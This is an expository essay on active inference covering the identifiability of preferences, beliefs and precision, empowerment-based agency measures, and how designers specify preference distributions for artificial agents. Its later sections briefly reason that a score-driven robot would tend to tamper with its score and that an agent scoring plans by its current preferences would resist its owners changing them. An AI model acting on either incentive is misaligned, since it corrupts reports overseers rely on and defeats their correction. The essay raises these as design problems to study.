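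They then simulated two groups of eight subjects, standing in for patients and healthy people, whose mean β differed by a quarter. Individuals within a group varied with a standard deviation of 0.135, so the gap between the groups was large. The software recovered the difference of a quarter, and it assigned subjects to the right group when it classified each one using data from the other fifteen. When the researchers repeated the exercise with identical groups, the model with no group effects had a probability of about 70%, and each model with a difference had a probability of less than 10%.

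This type of test is called *parameter recovery*, and *As One and Many* (2025) describes it as common practice. Because the same model produces and explains the data, the test shows that the method can find the right parameter values if the theory is true of the subjects, but not that the theory is true of real people. Schwartenbeck and Friston's groups differed only in β, so they didn't test whether the software could tell a group with unusual precision from one with unusual preferences. They do warn that two unknowns can have similar effects on behaviour, and they recommend checking for this.

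### Three people who make the same choices

Suppose a woman walks to a bakery on 82% of Saturdays, hoping to buy a loaf that it doesn't always have. Coming home without the loaf is no worse for her than staying at home, and we can ignore anything she learns from the trip. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the loaf being there, and *u* its utility, meaning how much higher its log preference is than that of having no loaf. The expected free energies of going and staying then differ by *p* × *u*, and the softmax gives

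log-odds of going = γ × p × u

A rate of 82% corresponds to log-odds of about 1.5. Ruth, Mina and Joan all go that often, for different reasons.

| | Ruth | Mina | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (γ) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability that the loaf is there (p) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Utility of the loaf (u) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Saturdays on which she goes | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Odds at which a bet on a wheel is as good as one on the bakery | 50% | 75% | 75% |
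| Goes after the baker phones to say the loaf is there | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Takes a walk that answers an idle question | 67% | 67% | 80% |

Ruth likes the loaf most, Mina is more hopeful of getting it, and Joan cares least but acts most consistently on what she prefers. Watching them for a thousand more Saturdays wouldn't distinguish these accounts, because all three predict the same visits. The umbrella example showed that a change in belief can offset a change in loss, and a change in precision can do the same.

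Friston writes that the right generative model for a patient guarantees, in principle, the best predictions about her. That is hard to dispute, but a model can fit everything a patient has done so far and still be the wrong one. If all three women learned that the bakery has the loaf only half the time, Ruth would visit as often as before, while Mina and Joan would visit on 73% of Saturdays. A therapist could not reduce Ruth's visits by correcting her expectations.

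The inferred preference also depends on what the observer includes in the model. Suppose Ruth treats the bakery's stock as a hidden state she wants to know about. If the loaf is as likely to be in stock as not, the information from the trip is worth 0.69 to her, so the loaf needs a utility of only 1.6, instead of 3, to explain the same visits. The same problem arose with the couriers, when the modeller had to decide whether the chance of a delay belonged to the state or the observation.

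### Observations that tell them apart

The simplest test is to ask each woman how likely the loaf is to be there. Ruth says 50%, and the other two say 75%. Stated probabilities can be slightly too hopeful, as the studies of contests found, and the probability someone reports may not be the one she acts on.

The experimenter can measure her confidence with a bet instead of relying on her word. She chooses between winning the loaf if the bakery has it and winning the loaf if a wheel with known odds stops on red. If *w* is the wheel's chance of red, the log-odds of betting on the bakery are γ × u × (p − w), which is zero when *w* equals *p*, whatever her precision or utility. Ruth is therefore indifferent when the wheel wins half the time, and Mina and Joan when it wins three quarters of the time. The test underestimates her confidence if she likes known odds for their own sake, as many people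 do. Mina, for example, might then switch to the wheel at 70%.

The third test changes the evidence but keeps the stakes the same. When the baker phones to say the loaf is there, *p* rises to 1 for everyone and the log-odds become γ × u, which is 3 for Ruth and 2 for the others. Dividing the original log-odds of 1.5 by the new value gives each woman's earlier belief without anyone asking her.

None of these tests distinguishes Mina from Joan, because each depends on precision and utility only through their product. In ordinary expected utility theory, the two women don't really differ, because halving all of someone's utilities and doubling her precision only changes the units. They do differ in active inference, which measures information in the same units as log preference. Suppose each can choose between two equally pleasant walks, one of which passes a poster that shows which of two films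 is playing. Both women think the films equally likely and don't care which it is. Seeing the poster is worth log 2, or 0.69, so Mina takes that walk 67% of the time and Joan 80%. But this test measures precision only if the theory is right about curiosity, since Mina could choose as Joan does if she valued information more than the theory predicts.

The maze includes a test of this kind. With log preferences of 4 and −4, an arm chosen blindly has an expected log preference of 0, the same as the cue. If the subject scores one move at a time, her first choice between the cue and an arm therefore depends only on precision and information. Once she has seen the cue, her choice between the correct arm and staying put depends on precision multiplied by the strength of her preferences. So Schwartenbeck and Friston are right that the two unknowns affect behaviour differently in this task, but the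 difference may be hard to see. With the 0.9 chance of reward used earlier, doubling her precision raises the share of first choices that favour the cue over a given arm from 58% to 66%. Over 128 such choices, the expected count rises from 74 to 84, and chance alone would typically shift either count by five or six.

### Enough data, and the right kind

*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes two problems. A model lacks *structural identifiability* if different versions of it produce the same observable behaviour, so no amount of data can separate them, as with the three women's ordinary Saturdays. It lacks *practical identifiability* if the versions produce different behaviour but the available data can't show which is right.

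*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its models to the decisions of large language models, found that adding choices between lotteries with known odds made one parameter identifiable in principle but had almost no practical benefit at realistic sample sizes. For another parameter, doubling the number of choices under uncertainty cut the estimation error by 27%, while adding the same number of lotteries instead gave no reliable improvement. Noisy choices also make inference harder. In simulations for *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), the average estimates of two other parameters stopped tracking the true values when more noise was added to people's actions.

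The same difficulty arises in perception experiments. According to *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024), a person's estimates reveal little more than the ratio of the uncertainty in her prior to the variability of her senses. In the bath example, doubling both precisions would leave the estimate at 35 degrees. In simulations, fixing one of the two unknowns at its true value made the other much easier to recover. The true values aren't known for real people, so the experimenter would have to measure the variability of their senses separately.

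Varying the quality of the evidence could also help here. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* reanalyses an experiment in which people judged the tilt of striped patches shown for different lengths of time, which produced five levels of sensory noise. At any single level, even 2,000 trials barely distinguished the candidate loss functions, and uncertainty about the loss function leaves the prior uncertain too. The best and worst candidates usually differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood over all the trials, so the best one made a typical response only about a quarter of one per cent more probable.

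When several parameter values fit the data equally well, the prior determines which estimate the fitting procedure returns. Suppose a person's choices reveal only the product of precision and preference strength, and that product is twice its default. With equally wide priors on both, the best estimate makes each 1.41 times its default, whether the person is twice as precise or has preferences twice as strong. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), which estimates separate preferences, habits and precisions for different situations, imposes explicit constraints to remove this ambiguity and concentrates on recovering differences between situations instead of exact values.

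### When the chooser may be irrational

So far, the observer has assumed that all three women choose by a softmax and tend to pick what they like. Suppose he drops the second assumption and considers a fourth woman, who dislikes the loaf, with a utility of −3, and tends to pick what she likes least, with a precision of −1. If she gives the loaf a probability of 0.5, her log-odds of going are also 1.5. She bets on the bakery and the wheel exactly as Ruth does, and the baker's phone call affects her in the same way.

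This account isn't much more complicated than Ruth's, since it only reverses two signs, though most people would reject it as perverse. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general point that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't tell an observer what an agent wants if he doesn't know how, or how well, the agent pursues it. To prefer Ruth's account, he has to assume that people don't systematically act against their own wishes, which is reasonable but doesn't come from watching them.

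Assuming that an agent is perfectly rational isn't enough to infer its preferences if its beliefs about its surroundings are also unknown. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine an observer who knows what a system would do in response to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than any experimenter knows. The observer then looks for pairs of an environment and a goal for which this behaviour would be optimal. The environment is the one the system supposedly believes it is in, which need not be the real one, and the goal is an event that the system tries to make happen at least once.

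McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system is the unique optimum for at least one such pair. In one pair that always works, any departure from what the system actually does permanently ruins its chances, much as an imagined disaster justified taking the leaky umbrella. Usually many other pairs fit as well, and they can differ greatly. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the ruinous explanation is often useful, but their framework gives no way to rank it below the others. They suspect that a theory of limited reasoning could provide one.

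An observer can misread an agent's beliefs even when he knows its goal. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.9 that it has already reached its goal. Pressing a red button would reach the goal again if it has, and pressing a green one would reach it for the first time if it hasn't. Reaching the goal once is enough, so the agent should press green. An observer who inferred its beliefs from this choice would conclude that it thinks it has probably failed, when it thinks it has probably succeeded.

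### Choices between outcomes

Choices can reveal more when the person judges a stretch of events instead of just acting. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider someone who sees two short records of what an agent did and what happened, and picks the better one. They propose that she scores each record by the reward it contains plus the value she expects to follow from where it ends:

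score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s<sub>T−1</sub>, a<sub>T−1</sub>) + V(s<sub>T</sub>)

The reward *r* represents a person's goals, and *V* includes her beliefs about what will happen next. For example, a chess player may prefer a game record in which her side captures the queen. The capture belongs in *V* because she wants it only as a way to win. If a learning system put it in *r*, the system would try to capture queens even when that didn't help it win.

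Their main theorem rests on two assumptions. The person's preferences over complete futures must follow from some reward function, and she must rank short records as she would rank the futures she imagines following them. The situation at the end of a record can affect those imagined futures only temporarily. Under these conditions, if some *r* and *V* together explain all her choices between records, then *r* correctly represents her preferences over complete futures, even if her beliefs about the world are false.

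The method can separate preferences from beliefs because the experimenter can vary the reward and the ending independently. If two records end in the same place, *V* cancels and only the rewards count. In the bakery example, the experimenter could show Ruth two films that both end with her at home at noon, one after she has eaten the loaf and one after she has gone without. Her choice between them would depend only on how much she likes the loaf. If the films stopped as she set off, her choice would also depend on her beliefs about the bakery.

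Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. The method needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the average error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future counted for more, and faster when the two records being compared ended in the same place.

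This is the most promising of these results for separating goals from beliefs, but it requires the person to see whether the outcomes satisfy her. Someone choosing between records that hide part of what happened could still mislead the learner. The simulated people also followed the choice rule the method assumed, with its noise level set to 1. Marklund and Van Roy then rescaled the learned rewards before measuring the error, so the test didn't address the difference between Mina and Joan.

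### Phenotyping artificial agents

In April 2026, Wilson and colleagues proposed using computational phenotyping to characterise agency in AI systems, including those not built on active inference. Their definition of agency requires that an agent act on beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and that an observer can explain those actions by its internal states.

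They measure agency by empowerment, defined as the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. They calculated it in a two-step version of the maze with three actions (left, right and cue), where one arm held cheese and the other an electric shock. They set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the true maze.

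| Situation | What the agent can distinguish | Empowerment | Level of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Going to the cue or to a side, as left and right look the same | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| Trapped on one side | Nothing, as every action has the same result | 0 bits | Zero |
| After the cue | All three actions | 1.585 bits | High |

Wilson and colleagues use these levels to reason about governance. They conclude that agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, those in the middle also respond to direct controls and to changes in their preferences, and those at the top need social or normative influence that engages their own model. The researchers did not test any existing AI system or fit a model to behaviour.

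The bakery problem doesn't affect the calculation of empowerment, which depends on the agent's forecasts and leaves out preferences and precision. But an observer who sees only behaviour doesn't know the forecasts. Ruth, Mina and Joan behave identically, yet if we count coming home empty-handed and staying at home as the same result, Ruth's empowerment is 0.32 bits, while Mina's and Joan's is 0.56, because they are surer that going will get them the loaf. A researcher can read an active inference agent's forecasts from its matrices. Most AI systems have no such matrices, so a researcher would have to infer the forecasts using tests like the bets and the phone call.

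The other criteria are less useful for telling agents apart. Wilson and colleagues say that rationality is guaranteed given the agent's model, and attribute unexpected behaviour to wrong beliefs, odd preferences or mistaken assumptions. This excludes little, since McGregor and colleagues' theorem shows that any deterministic program is optimal for some beliefs and goal. The governance conclusions have a simpler problem, because the three levels describe situations rather than agents. An agent's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.585 bits when it visits the cue, then falls to 0 when it gets the cheese, so the proposal would recommend three kinds of control for the same agent within two moves. The levels also depend on how the modeller describes the maze. Wilson and colleagues note that in a standard software version with 24 possible observations, empowerment is at its maximum from the start.

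Researchers can restart an AI system thousands of times and vary the evidence while keeping the stakes the same, which they cannot do with patients, so they can make 15,000 comparisons. Anyone who wants to govern an agent by changing its preferences would need results like these first, because if the regulator mistakes a false belief for a desire, the agent will keep acting on that belief.

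## Specifying values for an artificial agent as preferred outcomes

The designer of an active inference agent writes its preference distribution C, so they don't have to infer what the agent wants from its behaviour. They still have to decide what to put in C. Filippo Torresan, Ryota Kanai and Manuel Baltieri complain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (December 2025) that researchers have given this question hardly any attention.

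### What the designer has to decide

Besides choosing between observations and hidden states, the designer decides which features of the world C covers. Suppose a robot carries tea along a corridor past a vase. If its model doesn't contain the vase, the robot has no preference about it. If the model does contain the vase, a designer with no preference about it might give "intact" and "broken" a probability of 0.5 each. A route that is certain to spare the vase then has a risk of 0.69 for this feature, and so does a route that is certain to break it. A route with an even chance of breaking the vase matches C exactly and has a risk of zero, so the robot takes that route if it can see the vase clearly afterwards and the routes are otherwise equal.

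The designer also decides how sharply C peaks. Torresan and colleagues call a preference *hard* if nearly all the probability is on one state, and *soft* if it is spread over several. If C is the same at every time step, the agent prefers to be at its goal immediately, and every step before it gets there counts against it. In *goal shaping*, the designer instead sets a separate C for each step, which gives the agent intermediate goals.

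Finally, the designer must decide whether the agent may revise C. Agents that learned their preferences by counting sometimes came to prefer holes in the ice. This is a good reason to keep C fixed, but doing so also preserves any mistakes the designer made in specifying it.

### Reward as a preferred observation

Researchers who test active inference on standard reinforcement learning problems often avoid most of these decisions. The environment already produces a reward at each step, so they add it to the agent's observations and set C to favour high rewards. Each observation is then a pair, such as a camera image and a score.

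A cleaning robot might get a score from 0 to 10 from a program that measures the dust left on the floor. The preference distribution C then encodes only that higher scores are better. The program determines what counts as clean and whether a dirty kitchen is worse than a dirty hall, so the designer still relies on a reward function. The robot also has a reason to tamper with the score.

According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, an active inference agent would pursue its own preferences in any environment, but a robot that prefers high scores has nothing to pursue in a house with no scoring program installed.

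Writing C directly removes this dependence, but Torresan and colleagues argue that it still amounts to designing a reward function. A hard preference corresponds to a sparse reward, which the agent gets only at the goal. A soft preference corresponds to a dense reward, which gives partial credit for getting close, and intermediate goals correspond to reward shaping in reinforcement learning. They also point out that goals don't emerge from reducing free energy alone. If they are right, a designer who switches to active inference gets an agent with a built-in drive to seek information, but specifying its goals takes as much work as before.

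### Four kinds of preference in a small maze

Torresan and colleagues compared hard and soft preferences, with and without intermediate goals. Their simulated agents started in the top left corner of an empty 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. The agents always knew which square they were in but had to learn where each move led. They kept no record of their past moves and had to infer them from what they observed. An episode lasted five steps, which allowed four moves, so there were 4⁴ = 256 possible plans. Only the six plans with two moves down and two moves right reach the goal. Ten agents of each kind ran 200 episodes.

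| Preference | Success | Routes to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents in every episode from the 8th on | Kept to one |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | Mostly kept to one |
| Soft, final goal only | Sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes | Found all six |
| Hard, final goal only | Smaller drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes | Found all six |

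Hard intermediate goals worked best because they left the agents little to decide. The designers had already chosen one of the six routes and specified each square along it. The agents found that route quickly and kept to it, so they learned less about where other moves led. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents that knew all six routes might cope better if something blocked one, but they didn't test this. They also accept that designers may be unable to specify the whole route in more complex environments.

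No plan could meet the soft intermediate goals. Each move in this maze has one definite result, so a plan can't spread the agent's probable location over several squares as C requires. All the plans had similar risks, which made it hard to tell successes from failures.

Without intermediate goals, the agents came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, because a vague forecast is closer to a sharp preference than a confident forecast of the wrong square is. Suppose C gives 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. A familiar, successful plan passes through three of those squares, at a risk of 4.61 each, and then reaches the goal at a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an untried plan leads, it forecasts a probability of 1/9 for every square at every step. The risk is then 1.91 per step and 7.6 in total, so on risk alone the agent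 prefers the untried plan.

Torresan and colleagues recommend soft preferences to limit this effect, but softening doesn't always help. If the probability in C falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) with each move away from the goal, the two totals are 9.3 and 2.5, a slightly wider gap than before. The experimental evidence for softening is also weak. Agents with only a final goal were at that goal for 15% of steps with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. They could reach it only on the fifth step, so the maximum was 20%, and they succeeded in roughly 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

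The agents still reached the goal most of the time because of how they chose their moves. For each possible move, they added up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next, rather than following the single most probable plan. All six successful plans begin with a move down or to the right. The agents' attraction to untried plans was also useful because agents that tried them learned where they led.

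### One scale for preferences and information

Advocates value the format partly because it makes preferences explicit. Wilson and colleagues stress that an agent's preferences appear in its model as log probabilities. This helps in a small model, where a designer can read C and change a single number. It helps much less when C refers to states that a neural network has learned and nobody can interpret.

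*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) describes expected free energy as a "common currency" that puts an agent's own preferences, another agent's welfare and the value of information on one scale. According to the paper, a reinforcement learning agent could make the same trade-offs, but its designer would have to add an exploration bonus separately.

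Scoring preferences and information on a common scale means the designer doesn't have to choose how to weigh them against each other, but the default weighting may be a bad one. Suppose a hospital robot prefers an undisturbed patient to a disturbed one by 3 to 1. Disturbing the patient then lowers an action's score by log 3, or 1.10. If waking the patient would answer a question with four equally likely answers, the information raises the score by log 4, or 1.39. The robot wakes the patient, even if nobody needs the answer. A preference of 5 to 1 would prevent this, but not if the question had six equally likely answers.

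### Human values as a list of probabilities

A list of preferred outcomes soon becomes too long to write, because thirty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways. Designers can shorten the list by setting a preferred probability for each feature separately and multiplying the probabilities, but this assumes that the value of one feature never depends on another. For example, a robot with a 95% preference for a silent fire alarm prefers silence by the same log-odds margin, 2.94, whether or not the building is on fire.

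The probabilities in C must also add up to one, so the agent's preferences depend on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. Suppose a care robot's C gives 0.9 to "patient content" and 0.1 to "patient bored". A second designer replaces "content" with fifty kinds of contentment, such as reading or talking to a friend, and divides the 0.9 equally among them, so each has a probability of 0.018. A plan that is certain to leave the patient reading now scores 4.0, and one that is certain to leave the patient bored scores 2.3. The robot prefers the lower score, so it chooses the plan that leaves the patient bored.

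The designer could instead keep each kind of contentment nine times as probable as boredom. The probability of boredom then falls to 0.2%, and an agent that matches C will aim for contentment 99.8% of the time instead of 90%. The designer therefore has to change either the relative probabilities of individual outcomes or the overall target.

If a designer tries to forbid a very bad outcome by giving it a probability of zero, the agent may be unable to use C to choose between plans. The outcome's log preference becomes minus infinity, so any plan with the slightest chance of it is infinitely bad. A robot can't reduce its chance of injuring someone to exactly zero, even by standing still, since a visitor could trip over it. If injury is the forbidden outcome, every plan is therefore equally bad.

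Using a tiny probability instead gives the outcome a finite penalty, which is smaller than it looks. Suppose C gives 0.9 to delivering a parcel safely, one in a million to injuring someone, and the rest to not delivering the parcel. Safe delivery then scores 2.2 higher than not delivering and 13.7 higher than injuring someone. If we ignore information gain, the robot will accept up to a 16% chance of injuring someone rather than leave the parcel undelivered.

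Lowering the probability of injury in C to one in a trillion only halves the risk of injury the robot will accept, to 8%, because the logarithm compresses small probabilities. To reduce the accepted risk to one in a million, C would have to give injury a probability with more than 950,000 zeros after the decimal point. In practice, the designer would enter a log preference of about −2.2 million directly, which is hard to distinguish from assigning a reward.

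Designers make mistakes, so they also need an agent that lets them change C. But the agent scores its plans by its current C. Suppose it prefers serving tea to serving coffee by 9 to 1, and its owners want to switch it to coffee. Allowing the change leads to outcomes that it currently scores 2.2 lower per cup, so it has a reason to prevent the change if it can, as a reward maximiser would.

### Proposals for aligning AI systems

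Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose that AI systems should hold all their goals lightly. They draw on the Buddhist idea of emptiness, according to which goals and beliefs are provisional and depend on context. In their formula for free energy, the agent's prior is raised to a power α:

F = E<sub>q</sub>[log q(s) − log p(o | s) − α log p(s)]

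A low α weakens the agent's priors, including those that express goals. Some researchers argue that this would make the agent less likely to pursue a single narrow objective regardless of the consequences, and more open to correction.

A low α weakens good goals as much as bad ones. With α at 0.1, a preference of 99 to 1 against harming someone shrinks to about 1.6 to 1. Laukkonen and colleagues would balance this with a principle of "boundless care", under which the agent gives high precision to signals of other beings' distress. This makes at least one goal firm again, and the designer has to choose that goal and specify what counts as distress.

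In their test, they prompted GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to reflect on their principles, rather than using an active inference agent. They report better scores on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely chatbots respond to hazardous requests. This is some evidence that the prompts help, but it isn't evidence for the formula. They concede that a full move to active inference may be premature.

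*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), which maps out research questions, suggests that an agent could align itself with someone by learning that person's model of the world. Active inference treats expectations as preferences, so learning what a person expects would also mean learning what they want. This doesn't follow if preferences are separate from forecasts. For example, a widow may expect to eat alone every evening without wanting to, and a helper that mistook this expectation for a preference would turn her visitors away.

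Even an agent that understands what others want may not care about it, and Albarracin and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. Their simulated agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other for 100 rounds. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent scores each move by

(1 − λ) × its own expected free energy + λ × its partner's expected free energy

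where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner's results count. If the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p*, it favours cooperating when 5λ is greater than 1 + *p*. It therefore needs a λ above 0.4 to favour cooperating with someone who is sure to cooperate, but only above 0.2 with someone who is sure to defect, because cheating a cooperator gains it more.

Pairs of agents with a λ of 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Pairs that learned to predict each other but had a λ of 0 almost never did. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with a λ of 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating and earned nothing, while its partner earned 5 points a round.

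The experiment provides little evidence about preference distributions, because the agents' C matrices didn't determine their moves. The program calculated expected free energy from the table of points, so the agents were maximising a weighted sum of two rewards, plus a bonus for information. Albarracin and colleagues accept that any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's results should behave the same way. The agents also knew exactly how many points each result gave their partner, whereas a system that served people would have to infer what they wanted.

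To prevent exploitation, Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on how much concern the partner seems to show. This would suit two traders, but a robot caring for a patient with advanced dementia might detect no concern from the patient and reduce its own.
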